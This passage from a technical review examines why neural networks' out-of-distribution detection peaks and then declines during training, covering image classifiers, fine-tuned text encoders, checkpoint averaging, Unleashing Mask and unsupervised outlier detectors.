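One of the two reasons Zhu and colleagues give is that loss on test images was still falling, so by definition ordinary overfitting could only have begun after epoch 100.

The other reason is empirical. If overfitting were the cause, the usual remedies should help, so the researchers tried stopping training early based on accuracy, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

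The remedies failed for DenseNet-101. Early stopping lowered FPR95 only from 38.3% to 37.8% in that comparison, and every setting of weight decay and dropout raised it, to between 47% and 68%. For WRN-40-4, early stopping raised FPR95 from 58.5% to 67.6%, but five of the six weight-decay and dropout settings lowered it to between 50% and 53%. Zhu and colleagues describe the benefits of such remedies as limited, which understates an improvement of six to eight points. The argument from failed remedies therefore holds only for DenseNet-101, although the argument from definition holds for both networks.

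### The atypical-example explanation

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical examples, training images unlike most of their class. They start from the images that the network still misclassifies at epoch 60. For each image $x$ with correct label $y$ they computed the margin,

$$f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)$$

which is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. The misclassified images lay close to the boundary between classes, and their energies indicated high uncertainty. On inspection they also looked unusual for their class. This fits earlier findings that networks learn typical examples first and leave the odd ones until late.

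After epoch 60, the network can reduce the loss much further only by fitting these remaining examples. Because they have little in common with the rest of their class, the network has to learn more varied features to fit them. Zhu and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional projection of the features, where they are more diverse at epoch 100 than at epoch 60. Over the same period, the network became more confident on both CIFAR-10 and OOD images.

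The gain on OOD images was large enough that the two energy distributions overlapped more at epoch 100. An OOD image might happen to match features that the network learned for odd training images, but this link between varied features and confidence on OOD images is unproven. The plots show only that the two changes happened together.

To test the explanation more directly, Zhu and colleagues took the network at epoch 60 and ranked the training images by their loss. They trained one copy further on a few hundred atypical images with high loss, and another on the same number of typical ones. Before this, the network correctly classified only 3.5% of the 200 most atypical CIFAR-10 images, but all of the typical ones.

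They made 12 such comparisons, with three set sizes for each combination of architecture and training set. Fine-tuning on typical images gave the lower FPR95 every time, by 0.5 to 14.5 points, with an average of 4.5. The table shows the results for the largest sets, next to the FPR95 of the ordinary final model.

| Training set and network | Images used | FPR95 after typical images | FPR95 after atypical images | FPR95 of final model |
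|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 500 | 58.7% | 59.3% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4 | 500 | 52.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 1,000 | 81.0% | 85.6% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-4 | 1,000 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 81.4% |

The direction is consistent, but the last column makes the results harder to interpret. If these tests used the same OOD datasets as the main results, nine of the 12 copies fine-tuned on typical images were worse at OOD detection than the final model, even though the final model had fitted every atypical image in the training set. For DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on a few hundred images of either kind harmed detection far more than the choice between typical and atypical images did. In ordinary training, the model is never trained on only a few hundred images, because the atypical ones are mixed with tens of thousands of others.

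The comparison is also confounded by update size, so the results support the explanation but do not settle it. The network already classified the typical images correctly, so their loss and gradients were small, and fine-tuning on them should have moved the parameters less. The atypical images may have done more harm because they caused larger updates, regardless of what they depicted. A fairer control would match the two copies on how far their parameters moved.

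Zhu and colleagues then tested the same idea on fully trained networks by building a method that makes them forget atypical examples.

### Text encoders over 20,000 steps

Text classifiers are usually built by taking an encoder network pre-trained on a large collection of general text and fine-tuning it on labelled examples of the task. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) tracked detection during fine-tuning. They criticised earlier work for usually testing detectors on a single checkpoint, often without a clear reason for choosing it.

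They fine-tuned three encoders, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on four datasets: film reviews from IMDB, short film-review sentences from SST-2, posts from 20 Newsgroups and questions from TREC-10. They saved checkpoints after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps and repeated everything with three random seeds. For OOD texts, they used the other datasets and four more, including image captions and news sentences.

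A step is one update on 32 texts, so 20,000 steps are about 9.5 epochs on SST-2 but 130 on TREC-10, which has fewer than 5,000 training questions. The results therefore average over very different amounts of repetition of the training data.

The study computed four out-of-distribution (OOD) scores at each checkpoint. Three were maximum softmax probability, energy and a Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. The fourth was TRUSTED, which the study introduced. It averages a text's vectors over all layers and projects the result onto many random directions. A text is scored as more likely to be OOD if it tends to fall near the edge of the training texts in its predicted class along these directions.

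Colombo and colleagues report that the models had converged after 3,000 steps and that validation loss had not risen even by 20,000. Detection still got worse with longer training for every combination of encoder and score except the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, which overtook TRUSTED on the same encoder past 10,000 steps.

The decline was more pronounced in the false-positive rate, which here measures how often familiar texts are wrongly flagged, than in AUROC. A user who looked only at AUROC would therefore have underestimated the rise in false alarms. The paper plots the curves and gives only one figure for the size of the changes in its text. On SST-2, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score varied by up to 0.10 between checkpoints.

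The figure of 3,000 steps to convergence is an average. The appendix reports about 2,000 steps for three of the datasets and 6,000 for 20 Newsgroups. Classification on 20 Newsgroups was therefore still improving at the early checkpoints, and a decline measured from them includes both the end of useful learning and whatever happens afterwards. The other three datasets give a cleaner test because accuracy was stable for most of the run.

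### The checkpoint before fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured how well RoBERTa detects OOD texts before any training on the task and after each of ten epochs of fine-tuning.

The pre-trained encoder has no trained output layer, so it can't produce softmax or energy scores, but distances in its feature space can still be measured. Uppaal and colleagues ran the ID training texts through the encoder without changing its parameters, then scored each new text by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class or by its distance to the nearest training text.

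They separated two kinds of shift. In a domain shift, the OOD texts come from a different dataset, which usually makes them far OOD. In the other kind, which is near OOD, the ID and OOD texts come from the same collection of news headlines and differ only in topic, so the detector has to recognise new classes within a familiar domain.

The table gives AUROC for fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy, along with classification accuracy at the same checkpoints.

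| ID and OOD data | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE (new domain) | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.928 | 0.922 |
| | Softmax | – | 0.757 | 0.808 | 0.833 |
| | Accuracy | 5% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| IMDB, SST-2 (new domain) | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
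| | Nearest neighbour | 0.967 | 0.894 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| | Softmax | – | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| | Accuracy | 50% | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| News headlines (new classes) | Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.829 | 0.872 | 0.887 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 0.816 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.924 |
| | Softmax | – | 0.739 | 0.794 | 0.844 |
| | Accuracy | 5% | 75% | 87% | 89% |

The encoder detected domain shifts best before any fine-tuning. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID data, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 on six of seven OOD datasets. On the seventh, IMDB reviews, it reached 0.990 with the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC of the distance-based scores fell within one epoch of fine-tuning and mostly kept falling with further epochs.

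Fine-tuning weakened OOD detection most clearly on the film reviews. With the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 was 0.4% before fine-tuning, 25% after one epoch and 62% after ten. The last nine epochs more than doubled the share of missed OOD texts without usefully improving accuracy, which was 94% after both the first and the tenth. The choice of checkpoint is less obvious on 20 Newsgroups, where accuracy rose by seven points while FPR95 rose from 22% to 29%.

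For new classes within the news domain, the pre-trained encoder's Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.550, barely above chance. One epoch of fine-tuning raised it to 0.829. The nearest-neighbour score also made most of its gain in that epoch. It reached 0.934 at epoch 3 and then fell to 0.924, a difference too small in a single run to count as a decline. The Mahalanobis and softmax scores were still near their best at epoch 10.

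The softmax score improved between the first and tenth epochs on all three pairs, including the two on which the distance scores got worse. Stopping early to improve the distance scores can therefore make the softmax score worse. The distance scores still beat softmax at every checkpoint in the table.

### Clusters of domains and clusters of classes

Uppaal and colleagues explain the contrast by the shape of the feature space. Before fine-tuning, the encoder places each domain in a tight cluster, with the classes mixed together inside it. On 20 Newsgroups, the angle between the centres of different classes averaged only 1.5 degrees. A text from another domain lands outside the cluster, which makes it easy to detect, but a headline on a new topic lands inside.

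Fine-tuning splits the cluster by class. After one epoch, the class centres of 20 Newsgroups were about 90 degrees apart. The training data now spans the space between them, and texts from other domains can end up there, closer to some class than before. The same change helps with headlines, because new topics no longer overlap with the old ones.

This account fits the first epoch well but explains the later ones less completely. Between epochs 1 and 10 on 20 Newsgroups, the average angle between a text and its class centre shrank from 24 to 14 degrees, so each class became more compact while detection by distance got worse. Zhu and colleagues describe nearly the reverse for images, where features became more varied as detection got worse. The measurements differ (an average angle for text, a visual impression from a projection for images), but spreading features cannot be the general cause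 of the decline if detection also gets worse while classes contract.

The near-perfect scores also call for some caution, because newsgroup posts, image captions and film reviews differ in length, layout and style as well as subject, and a detector could separate them by format alone. Such a detector would be useful for catching input from the wrong source, but not for recognising an unfamiliar request written in a familiar style, as the results on headlines show.

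The pre-trained RoBERTa encoder has completed a long training run on general text, so it is not half-trained in the same sense as DenseNet-101 at epoch 60. Its pre-training data may well have included text much like the OOD examples, which are "OOD" only relative to the later task. Its success shows that task training can erase useful distinctions, but it does not show that stopping pre-training early would preserve them.

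The frozen encoder also classifies poorly. With only a new output layer trained on top of it, it reached 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, even with the best of the three training methods, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after ten. Someone who wants both accurate labels and the original detector would need to keep both the frozen and the fine-tuned networks.

### Where the text studies disagree

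Both text studies found that distance-based detection can decline after accuracy has levelled off, but some of their results conflict. Colombo and colleagues reported that the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa was the only combination of detector and model that longer training did not harm. Uppaal and colleagues found that the same combination declined on both domain shifts they tracked by epoch. The softmax score got worse with training in the earlier study but mostly improved in the later one.

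Several differences between the studies could be responsible. Colombo and colleagues averaged over four training sets and many OOD datasets, used batches of 32 and measured the distance to the predicted class. Uppaal and colleagues tracked three pairs, used batches of four and measured the distance to the nearest class. Averages can also hide opposite trends on different datasets. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so the exception for RoBERTa should not serve as a rule for choosing a detector.

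Colombo and colleagues used three seeds throughout, whereas Uppaal and colleagues report single runs and check only two dataset pairs with averages over three runs. Those averages match the single-run figures to every printed digit, which would be surprising for separate fine-tuning runs, so they are little help in judging how much the results vary.

### Current language models

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures OOD detection at successive checkpoints of a current language model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the nearest recent work, a study in which large language models detected OOD texts well without fine-tuning and fine-tuning on ID data could improve detection further. The first result agrees with the RoBERTa experiments, but the second agrees with them only for new classes within a domain. Neither result shows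 whether detection peaks during fine-tuning, because the study compares models only before and after it.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) uses intermediate checkpoints from the pre-training runs of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint and then measured its performance. They also report "OOD performance", meaning scores on ten general benchmarks outside the fine-tuning task. These scores don't measure anomaly detection, because a model can answer unfamiliar questions well and still be unable to flag them as unfamiliar. The checkpoints are public, so they could be used to test detection.

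### A peak does not identify its cause

Testing successive checkpoints can establish that detection peaked before training ended. A long decline over many checkpoints, repeated with new seeds, is hard to attribute to chance. But many things change together during training, and the detection curve alone cannot show which of them caused the decline. Between epochs 60 and 100, for example, DenseNet-101 fitted its atypical images, its training loss approached zero, and its learning rate fell from roughly 0.035 to almost zero on a standard cosine schedule.

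All four schedules that Zhu and colleagues tried lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so they do not remove this last confound. Smaller steps let a network settle into solutions that larger steps would keep moving it away from, and this could affect detection whether or not the data contain atypical images.

A more decisive experiment would continue training two copies of the epoch-60 network on the same schedule, with the same number of updates. One copy would train on the full dataset and the other on the dataset without the images still misclassified at epoch 60. If atypical examples cause the decline, the second copy should keep most of its ability to detect OOD images up to epoch 100. If both copies decline equally, something other than the atypical examples is the cause.

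## Interventions that undo late learning or combine checkpoints

A detection curve cannot isolate the cause of a decline, so a better test is to change one suspected cause. If late learning harms detection, reversing it in a finished network should restore detection, while a similar procedure that leaves it in place should not. This control matters because any extra training could shift a detector's scores.

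Zhu and colleagues proposed that networks lose detection ability by fitting atypical examples, and they designed an intervention called Unleashing Mask based on that explanation. Two other groups combined the parameters of many checkpoints into one network, which is a less direct test of whether earlier checkpoints have something the final model has lost.

### How Unleashing Mask works

Zhu and colleagues need a way to choose how much learning to undo. The final model has a training loss near zero and classifies almost every training image correctly, so its loss no longer shows which images it learned late. They therefore take a copy of the network and set a small random share of the weights in each layer to zero, 2.5% for CIFAR-10 and 3% for CIFAR-100.

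They expect the network to fail on atypical images first, because its performance on them depends on exact parameter values. The images they show fit this. After a few weights were removed at random, the network failed mostly on images with unclear outlines or busy backgrounds, and after more were removed, it also failed on simple images. Removing the smallest weights did not separate the simple images from the others.

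The average training loss of the damaged copy becomes the target. It was 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 1.20 for CIFAR-100. The method then discards the copy and fine-tunes the original network on the ordinary training images with the objective

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = \left| L(\theta) - b \right| + b, \qquad b = L(m \odot \theta^*)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\theta^*$ the parameters of the final model, $m$ the mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplication weight by weight. The target $b$ stays constant during fine-tuning.

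The absolute value reverses the direction of training when the loss is below the target. Suppose the target $b$ is 0.10, the learning rate is 0.01, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in some parameter. If the batch loss is 0.30, the objective is also 0.30, and the update lowers the parameter by 0.02, which cuts the loss to about 0.26. If the batch loss is 0.02, the objective is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. Its slope is now −2, so the update raises the parameter by 0.02, and the loss rises to about 0.06. The loss eventually hovers around 0.10.

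*Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced the same objective, called flooding, to improve ordinary test performance. Unleashing Mask uses the mask only to set the flood level $b$ for fine-tuning, so the method amounts to applying flooding to a fully trained network.

Zhu and colleagues chose the share of weights to remove by using Tiny ImageNet as an OOD validation set, which they kept out of the final tests. This is fairer than using the test anomalies to choose a checkpoint, but it still requires OOD images of some kind.

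### A variant that keeps the original weights

Fine-tuning towards a higher loss can damage the classifier. The second version of the method, Unleashing Mask Adopts Pruning, keeps the weights fixed and learns which ones to switch off. Each weight gets a trainable score, and the network uses only the weights whose scores pass a threshold. Gradients from the same objective update the scores, so the masked network's loss settles at the target.

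The method uses the first, random mask only to set the target, and keeps the second, learned mask. A user can switch the learned mask on to compute the OOD score and off to classify, which preserves the original accuracy exactly. Storing the mask takes one extra bit per weight, and getting both a label and a score for an input takes a second pass through the network.

The variant also allows the study's best control. When Zhu and colleagues learned masks with the ordinary loss, switching off 20%, 50% or 80% of the weights, detection did not improve on the original network. It did improve, over a wide range of pruning rates, when they used the loss target, which prevents the loss from returning to zero. The weights were identical in both cases, so the gain came from the loss target and not from pruning or extra optimisation alone.

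### Detection gains and their costs

The table shows energy-score results averaged over seven OOD datasets and several runs. Accuracy for the pruning variant is measured with the mask switched off.

| Training set and network | Version | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | Final model | 42.69% | 0.921 | 94.01% |
| | Unleashing Mask | 33.29% | 0.937 | 92.80% |
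| | Pruning variant | 30.71% | 0.940 | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4 | Final model | 58.47% | 0.877 | 93.86% |
| | Unleashing Mask | 40.40% | 0.917 | 92.68% |
| | Pruning variant | 50.23% | 0.888 | 93.86% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | Final model | 78.46% | 0.763 | 74.86% |
| | Unleashing Mask | 74.05% | 0.762 | 64.55% |
| | Pruning variant | 72.21% | 0.756 | 74.86% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-4 | Final model | 81.37% | 0.740 | 75.01% |
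| | Unleashing Mask | 74.29% | 0.761 | 59.08% |
| | Pruning variant | 68.20% | 0.774 | 75.01% |

On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned networks mistake far fewer OOD images for in-distribution ones and lose only about one point of accuracy. DenseNet-101's FPR95 falls by 9.4 points, several times the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, the same network loses ten points of accuracy, which few people would accept for a 4.4-point improvement in FPR95 and none in AUROC. The pruning variant avoids the loss of accuracy, but DenseNet-101's AUROC still falls slightly.

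The averages combine different results for near and far OOD images. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 41.6% on textures and from 59.1% to 46.3% on iNaturalist. On CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of objects and animals closely resemble CIFAR-10's, FPR95 barely changed, from 54.65% to 54.62%, and AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.883.

With the two datasets swapped, detection got worse. The CIFAR-100 DenseNet's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images rose from 82.2% to 89.6%, and its AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.661. For WRN-40-4 on the same pair, AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.639 with fine-tuning and to 0.608 with the pruning variant. Keeping the classifier's labels intact therefore did not protect its detection of near-OOD images. This resembles the news-headline experiment with RoBERTa, where more training on the task made unfamiliar classes easier to detect.

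Unleashing Mask also improved OOD detection for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With the energy score, average FPR95 fell from 57.5% to 47.3%, and AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.847. Zhu and colleagues set the target loss at about 0.6, this time using SVHN as the validation set. All four test sets contained textures, scenes or living things, so the experiment does not settle whether near OOD detection suffers at that scale. The paper reports no accuracy figures for these fine-tuned models.

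Fine-tuning in the main experiments lasted 100 epochs, as long as the original training run, but 20 epochs were enough. After 20 epochs, the CIFAR-10 DenseNet had an FPR95 of 33.0% and an accuracy of 91.7%.

A better score can improve detection more than Unleashing Mask does. ASH-S, which trims the network's activations before computing energy, had an FPR95 of 25.9% on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network without any fine-tuning. Adding Unleashing Mask lowered that to 23.9%, a gain of 1.9 points, compared with 9.4 with plain energy. A different score can therefore avoid much of the error that Unleashing Mask corrects under plain energy.

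### Compared with the usual remedies

Unleashing Mask did better than early stopping, dropout and weight decay. On DenseNet-101, it lowered FPR95 to 33.7%, compared with 37.8% for the best of those three.

On WRN-40-4, which had benefited from most of those remedies, it reached 40.4%, compared with 50.2% for the best remedy, weight decay of 0.01. The pruning variant only tied with weight decay, and a dropout rate of 0.4 came within a point of both without reducing accuracy. Under ODIN, though, the pruning variant was the best, at 47.0%, so its ranking depends on which score is used.

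These results support controlling the loss directly, since most remedies discourage a near-zero loss without preventing it. They are weaker evidence about atypical examples. Update size confounded the earlier test on typical and atypical images, and Unleashing Mask does not provide the control that test lacked, because it fine-tunes on the whole training set without identifying the atypical images.

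### Averaging and pruning over a training run

Combining checkpoints is a gentler intervention. A simple average of several checkpoints' parameters produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, used averaging because detection was both declining and unstable. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. AUROC rose, fell while test error was still improving, and then swung sharply between neighbouring checkpoints even though test error hardly changed. Small random changes to the final weights caused similar swings. How well the last checkpoint of a run detects anomalies may therefore depend partly on luck, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between two single checkpoints.

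Averaging all checkpoints from epoch 100 onwards smoothed the swings but did not remove the decline. To remove it, Cheng and colleagues used iterative pruning. They trained the network, deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. After nine rounds, about 13% of the weights remained.

With maximum softmax probability as the score, pruning lowered FPR95 from 50.0% to 46.2% for ResNet-18, and adding averaging lowered it to 46.0%. For the wider WRN-28-10, pruning lowered it from 46.2% to 41.6%, and adding averaging lowered it to 37.2%. The study does not report averaging without pruning in this comparison, so the separate contribution of averaging is unknown. For ResNet-18, the 0.2-point improvement from adding averaging is smaller than the spread between runs.

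They argue that large networks pick up many weak, redundant features that familiar and unfamiliar images share. In support, they show that as a network was widened, its accuracy kept rising while AUROC rose and then fell. This explanation competes with the atypical-example account, because the damage would come from surplus capacity and not from particular training images. It also seems to conflict with the pruning control of Zhu and colleagues, where pruning alone had no effect. But the two procedures differ, since one retrains the surviving weights from an early state and the other selects among fully trained weights.

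### Early checkpoints against late ones

Shinohara and Aizawa (2026) make the most direct comparison of checkpoint ranges in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each one. They started from trainable weight averaging, an existing method that combines the saved checkpoints in a weighted sum and learns the coefficients by minimising the ordinary classification loss for another 50 epochs.

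They added a correction for overconfidence. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each built from just two vectors, and earlier work had linked the largest of these to overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Shinohara and Aizawa extract that component from the final layer of every checkpoint and let training adjust it separately:

$$\theta^* = \sum_m \alpha_m \theta_m - \sum_m \beta_m r_m$$

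The vector $\theta_m$ contains the parameters of checkpoint $m$, and $r_m$ keeps only the largest component of $\theta_m$ and is zero elsewhere. Training sets the coefficients $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$. When $\beta_m$ is zero, the formula reduces to the standard method.

They then varied the range of checkpoints that training could draw on. The table gives results with the energy score.

| Checkpoint range (epochs) | AUROC, standard | AUROC, corrected | FPR95, standard | FPR95, corrected |
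|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 51 | 0.794 | 0.844 | 89.3% | 83.2% |
| 0 to 101 | 0.835 | 0.859 | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| 0 to 151 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| 101 to 151 | 0.794 | 0.811 | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| 101 to 200 | 0.789 | 0.802 | 86.3% | 85.5% |

Checkpoints from the first half of the run gave the best detection with either method. Detection was worse when the range extended to epoch 151 (third row), even though every weighted sum of the first hundred or so checkpoints was still available, because training on the classification loss led to a different sum. This fits the general claim that lowering the classification loss can worsen detection.

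The learning rate is a serious confounder, because it fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. The early range consists almost entirely of checkpoints from the high learning rate, and the late ranges of checkpoints from lower ones. Large steps leave checkpoints further apart, so the weighted sum can combine more varied directions. The benefit could come from that variety rather than from the checkpoints being early, and repeating the experiment with a constant learning rate would help to separate the two explanations. Shinohara and Aizawa do not say which OOD images they used for this comparison, and they give no error bars.

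Combining checkpoints did not by itself improve OOD detection. With the energy score, the standard method had a lower AUROC than 50 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on all three OOD datasets. On SVHN, for example, it scored 0.835, compared with 0.848 for fine-tuning. The corrected version reached 0.884 on SVHN and also had the highest accuracy, at 75.0% compared with 73.9% for fine-tuning, but its AUROC on textures was slightly lower than fine-tuning's.

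The ranking was different with the Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from features. On SVHN, the corrected version had been best with the energy score but was now worst, with an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.712 for fine-tuning and 0.841 for the standard method. On textures, the corrected version was slightly ahead of both, and on scenes all three were close to chance. Shinohara and Aizawa say that their results do not establish why the ranking on SVHN changed.

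### Forgetting atypical examples, or lowering confidence

Unleashing Mask shows that a finished classifier can recover some ability to detect far OOD images when its training loss rises again. Whether it does so by forgetting atypical examples depends on how the extra loss is distributed across the training images, and the objective controls only the average. An average of 0.10 could mean that 2% of the images have a loss of 5 and the rest almost none, or that the network assigns about 90% probability to the correct class of every image. As Ishida and colleagues point out, a network can still memorise its training data under flooding, because the loss can be positive even when every training image is classified correctly.

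There is some reason to expect the loss to concentrate on atypical images. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. The gradient is therefore forty times as large for an image at 0.60 as for one at 0.99, and when the objective is reversed, the correct class's logit falls fastest for the images with the lowest $p$. But the published results give only the average loss after fine-tuning, not its distribution over images.

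*AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) criticises flooding for treating all examples as equally difficult, and sets a separate target loss for each one. It aims to improve ordinary test performance, but the same method could distinguish between the two explanations. One network would be trained with high targets only for atypical images, and another with the same average loss spread evenly across all images. If the benefit comes from forgetting, the first network should detect anomalies better.

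The competing explanation concerns the size of the logits. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) note that once a network classifies an image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give a loss of 0.127, while logits of 6 and 0 give a loss of 0.002 without changing the predicted class. They found that logits grew during training for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Lowering confidence improves detection only if confidence falls more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

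Their remedy divides each logit vector by its length during training, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the vector's direction. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-40-2, this cut average FPR95 with the softmax score from 49.5% to 15.7%. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, and AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857. These gains are much larger than those from Unleashing Mask, but the networks and OOD datasets differ, and none of the six datasets used here was near OOD.

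At the setting used for CIFAR-10, the lowest possible value of the normalised loss is practically zero, so the network can still fit every atypical image. Large improvements are therefore possible without undoing late learning or forgetting these images. This does not prove that atypical examples are harmless, because changing the loss affects the whole training run and may produce different features.

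Two results from Zhu and colleagues are also hard to explain as a simple reversal of late learning. Unleashing Mask detected anomalies better than the best intermediate checkpoint of the original run, but a method that only reversed late learning should at most match that checkpoint. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell by ten points, which is hard to attribute to forgetting a few atypical images. A broad reduction in confidence and class knowledge would explain the lower accuracy, the better far OOD detection and the worse near OOD detection.

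On balance, the intervention better supports the claim that a near-zero training loss harms confidence-based scores than the claim that atypical examples cause the harm. Zhu and colleagues tested it with softmax, ODIN, energy and ASH-S, which are all computed from the network's outputs, so a test with a score based on feature distance would be informative.

Confidence cannot fully explain the late decline, however. The text encoders lost detection ability even under distance scores that ignore the outputs. When Cheng and colleagues scored images by their distance to the nearest training features, pruning and averaging lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 34.4% to 25.3% with almost no change in accuracy. They also report gains in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whichever the network was trained on, a task on which Unleashing Mask had mostly failed. Some of the detection ability that a network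 loses by the end of training, or never had because of its size, must therefore depend on its features.

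## Outlier detectors trained without labels

The classifiers discussed so far trained on clean data. An unsupervised outlier detector trains on a contaminated set, which already contains the anomalies it has to find. For example, a bank may have records of a million card payments and know that some are fraudulent, but not which ones.

A common approach is to train an autoencoder on the whole dataset and report the records with the highest reconstruction error as outliers. This works only while the network reconstructs ordinary records better than unusual ones, and enough training can remove that difference.

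### Removing the outliers from the training data

*GradStop* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the outliers cause the decline. The shuttle dataset they used has 49,097 records with nine measurements each, and 7.15% of the records are outliers. The loss of an autoencoder trained on all the records kept falling, while its AUROC fluctuated and at times declined. When they removed the outliers before training, AUROC did not degrade.

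*EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast on two datasets. AUROC rose steadily and then levelled off when the training data was clean, but fluctuated widely when it was contaminated, although the loss curve showed no sign of this instability.

These comparisons are better causal evidence than a detection curve alone, because the researchers changed only whether the outliers were present. But they cover very few datasets, and both papers plot the decline without stating its size. They also don't prove that training on clean data always prevents a decline, since Zhu and colleagues' image classifiers got worse at detection with no anomalies in their training data.

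### Inlier priority

An autoencoder can find outliers in its own training set because it tends to fit the common examples first. Wang, Zeng and colleagues called this tendency inlier priority in a 2019 paper. Their network learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, and its loss on that task served as the outlier score. According to the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the team found that both the size and the direction of the gradient favoured the inliers.

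The effect comes from adding up gradients. Suppose a dataset has 9,904 inliers whose gradients have length 1 and all point the same way, and 96 outliers whose gradients have length 10 and point in random directions. The inlier gradients sum to a vector of length 9,904. The outlier gradients mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of roughly $10\sqrt{96} \approx 98$. The inliers therefore contribute about a hundred times as much to the update as the outliers.

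For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on one example falls by about $\eta$ times the dot product of its gradient and the total gradient. If the outliers' gradients are on average at right angles to the inliers', each inlier's loss falls by about $9{,}904\eta$ and the average outlier's by about $100\eta$.

This advantage does not last, because the inliers' gradients shrink once the network fits them well. If they shrink to 0.1 while the outliers' stay at 10, the inliers' gradients sum to 990, still about ten times the outliers' sum. But each inlier's loss falls by $99\eta$, slightly less than the average outlier's. From then on, the outliers' losses fall faster on average, and the gap narrows.

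This example has the same proportions as cover, a dataset with 0.96% outliers on which Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients. Individual outliers had larger gradients than inliers throughout training, but the inliers' combined gradient was often larger than the outliers' and almost entirely determined the early updates.

### When the gap between the losses widens

Zhang and colleagues also derived a condition under which the gap between the two average losses must grow. At training step $t$, it is

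$$r_t > R\cos\theta_t + \sqrt{R^2\cos^2\theta_t + 2R + 1}$$

Here $R$ is the number of inliers divided by the number of outliers, $r_t$ is the length of the summed inlier gradient divided by the length of the summed outlier gradient, and $\theta_t$ is the angle between these two summed gradients. When the inequality holds, the average inlier loss falls faster than the average outlier loss.

The proof assumes that each group's total loss is smooth, meaning there is a limit on how quickly its gradient can change as the parameters move. It also assumes that the learning rate is small enough that both losses fall at every step.

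In the example above, $R$ is about 103 and the angle is 90 degrees, so the threshold is $\sqrt{2R+1} \approx 14.4$. At the start, $r_t$ is about 101, so the gap must widen. Once the inliers' gradients shrink to 0.1, $r_t$ is about 10 and the gap is no longer guaranteed to widen. If the two sums pointed in the same direction, the threshold would rise to $2R + 1$, or about 207, because every step that helped the inliers would also help the outliers.

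The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the gap can widen even when the inequality fails. It also concerns average losses, whereas AUROC depends on how individual examples rank by loss. A few outliers with very large losses could keep the average gap wide while the network learned to reconstruct the other outliers.

### Opposite curves on the same data

Whether detection improves or worsens during training depends on the detector as well as the data. Zhang and colleagues found that on the vowels dataset (1,456 records, 3.43% outliers), an autoencoder's AUROC rose throughout training, while DeepSVDD's fell from the start.

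DeepSVDD maps each record to a point and trains the network to pull all the points towards a fixed centre. A record's distance from the centre is its outlier score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this objective weakens the advantage inliers get from being more numerous, because outliers lie far from the centre and their distances can shrink the most. A useful stopping rule would have to stop DeepSVDD immediately on the vowels dataset but let the autoencoder continue, and it would have to distinguish the two cases without labels.

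### EntropyStop

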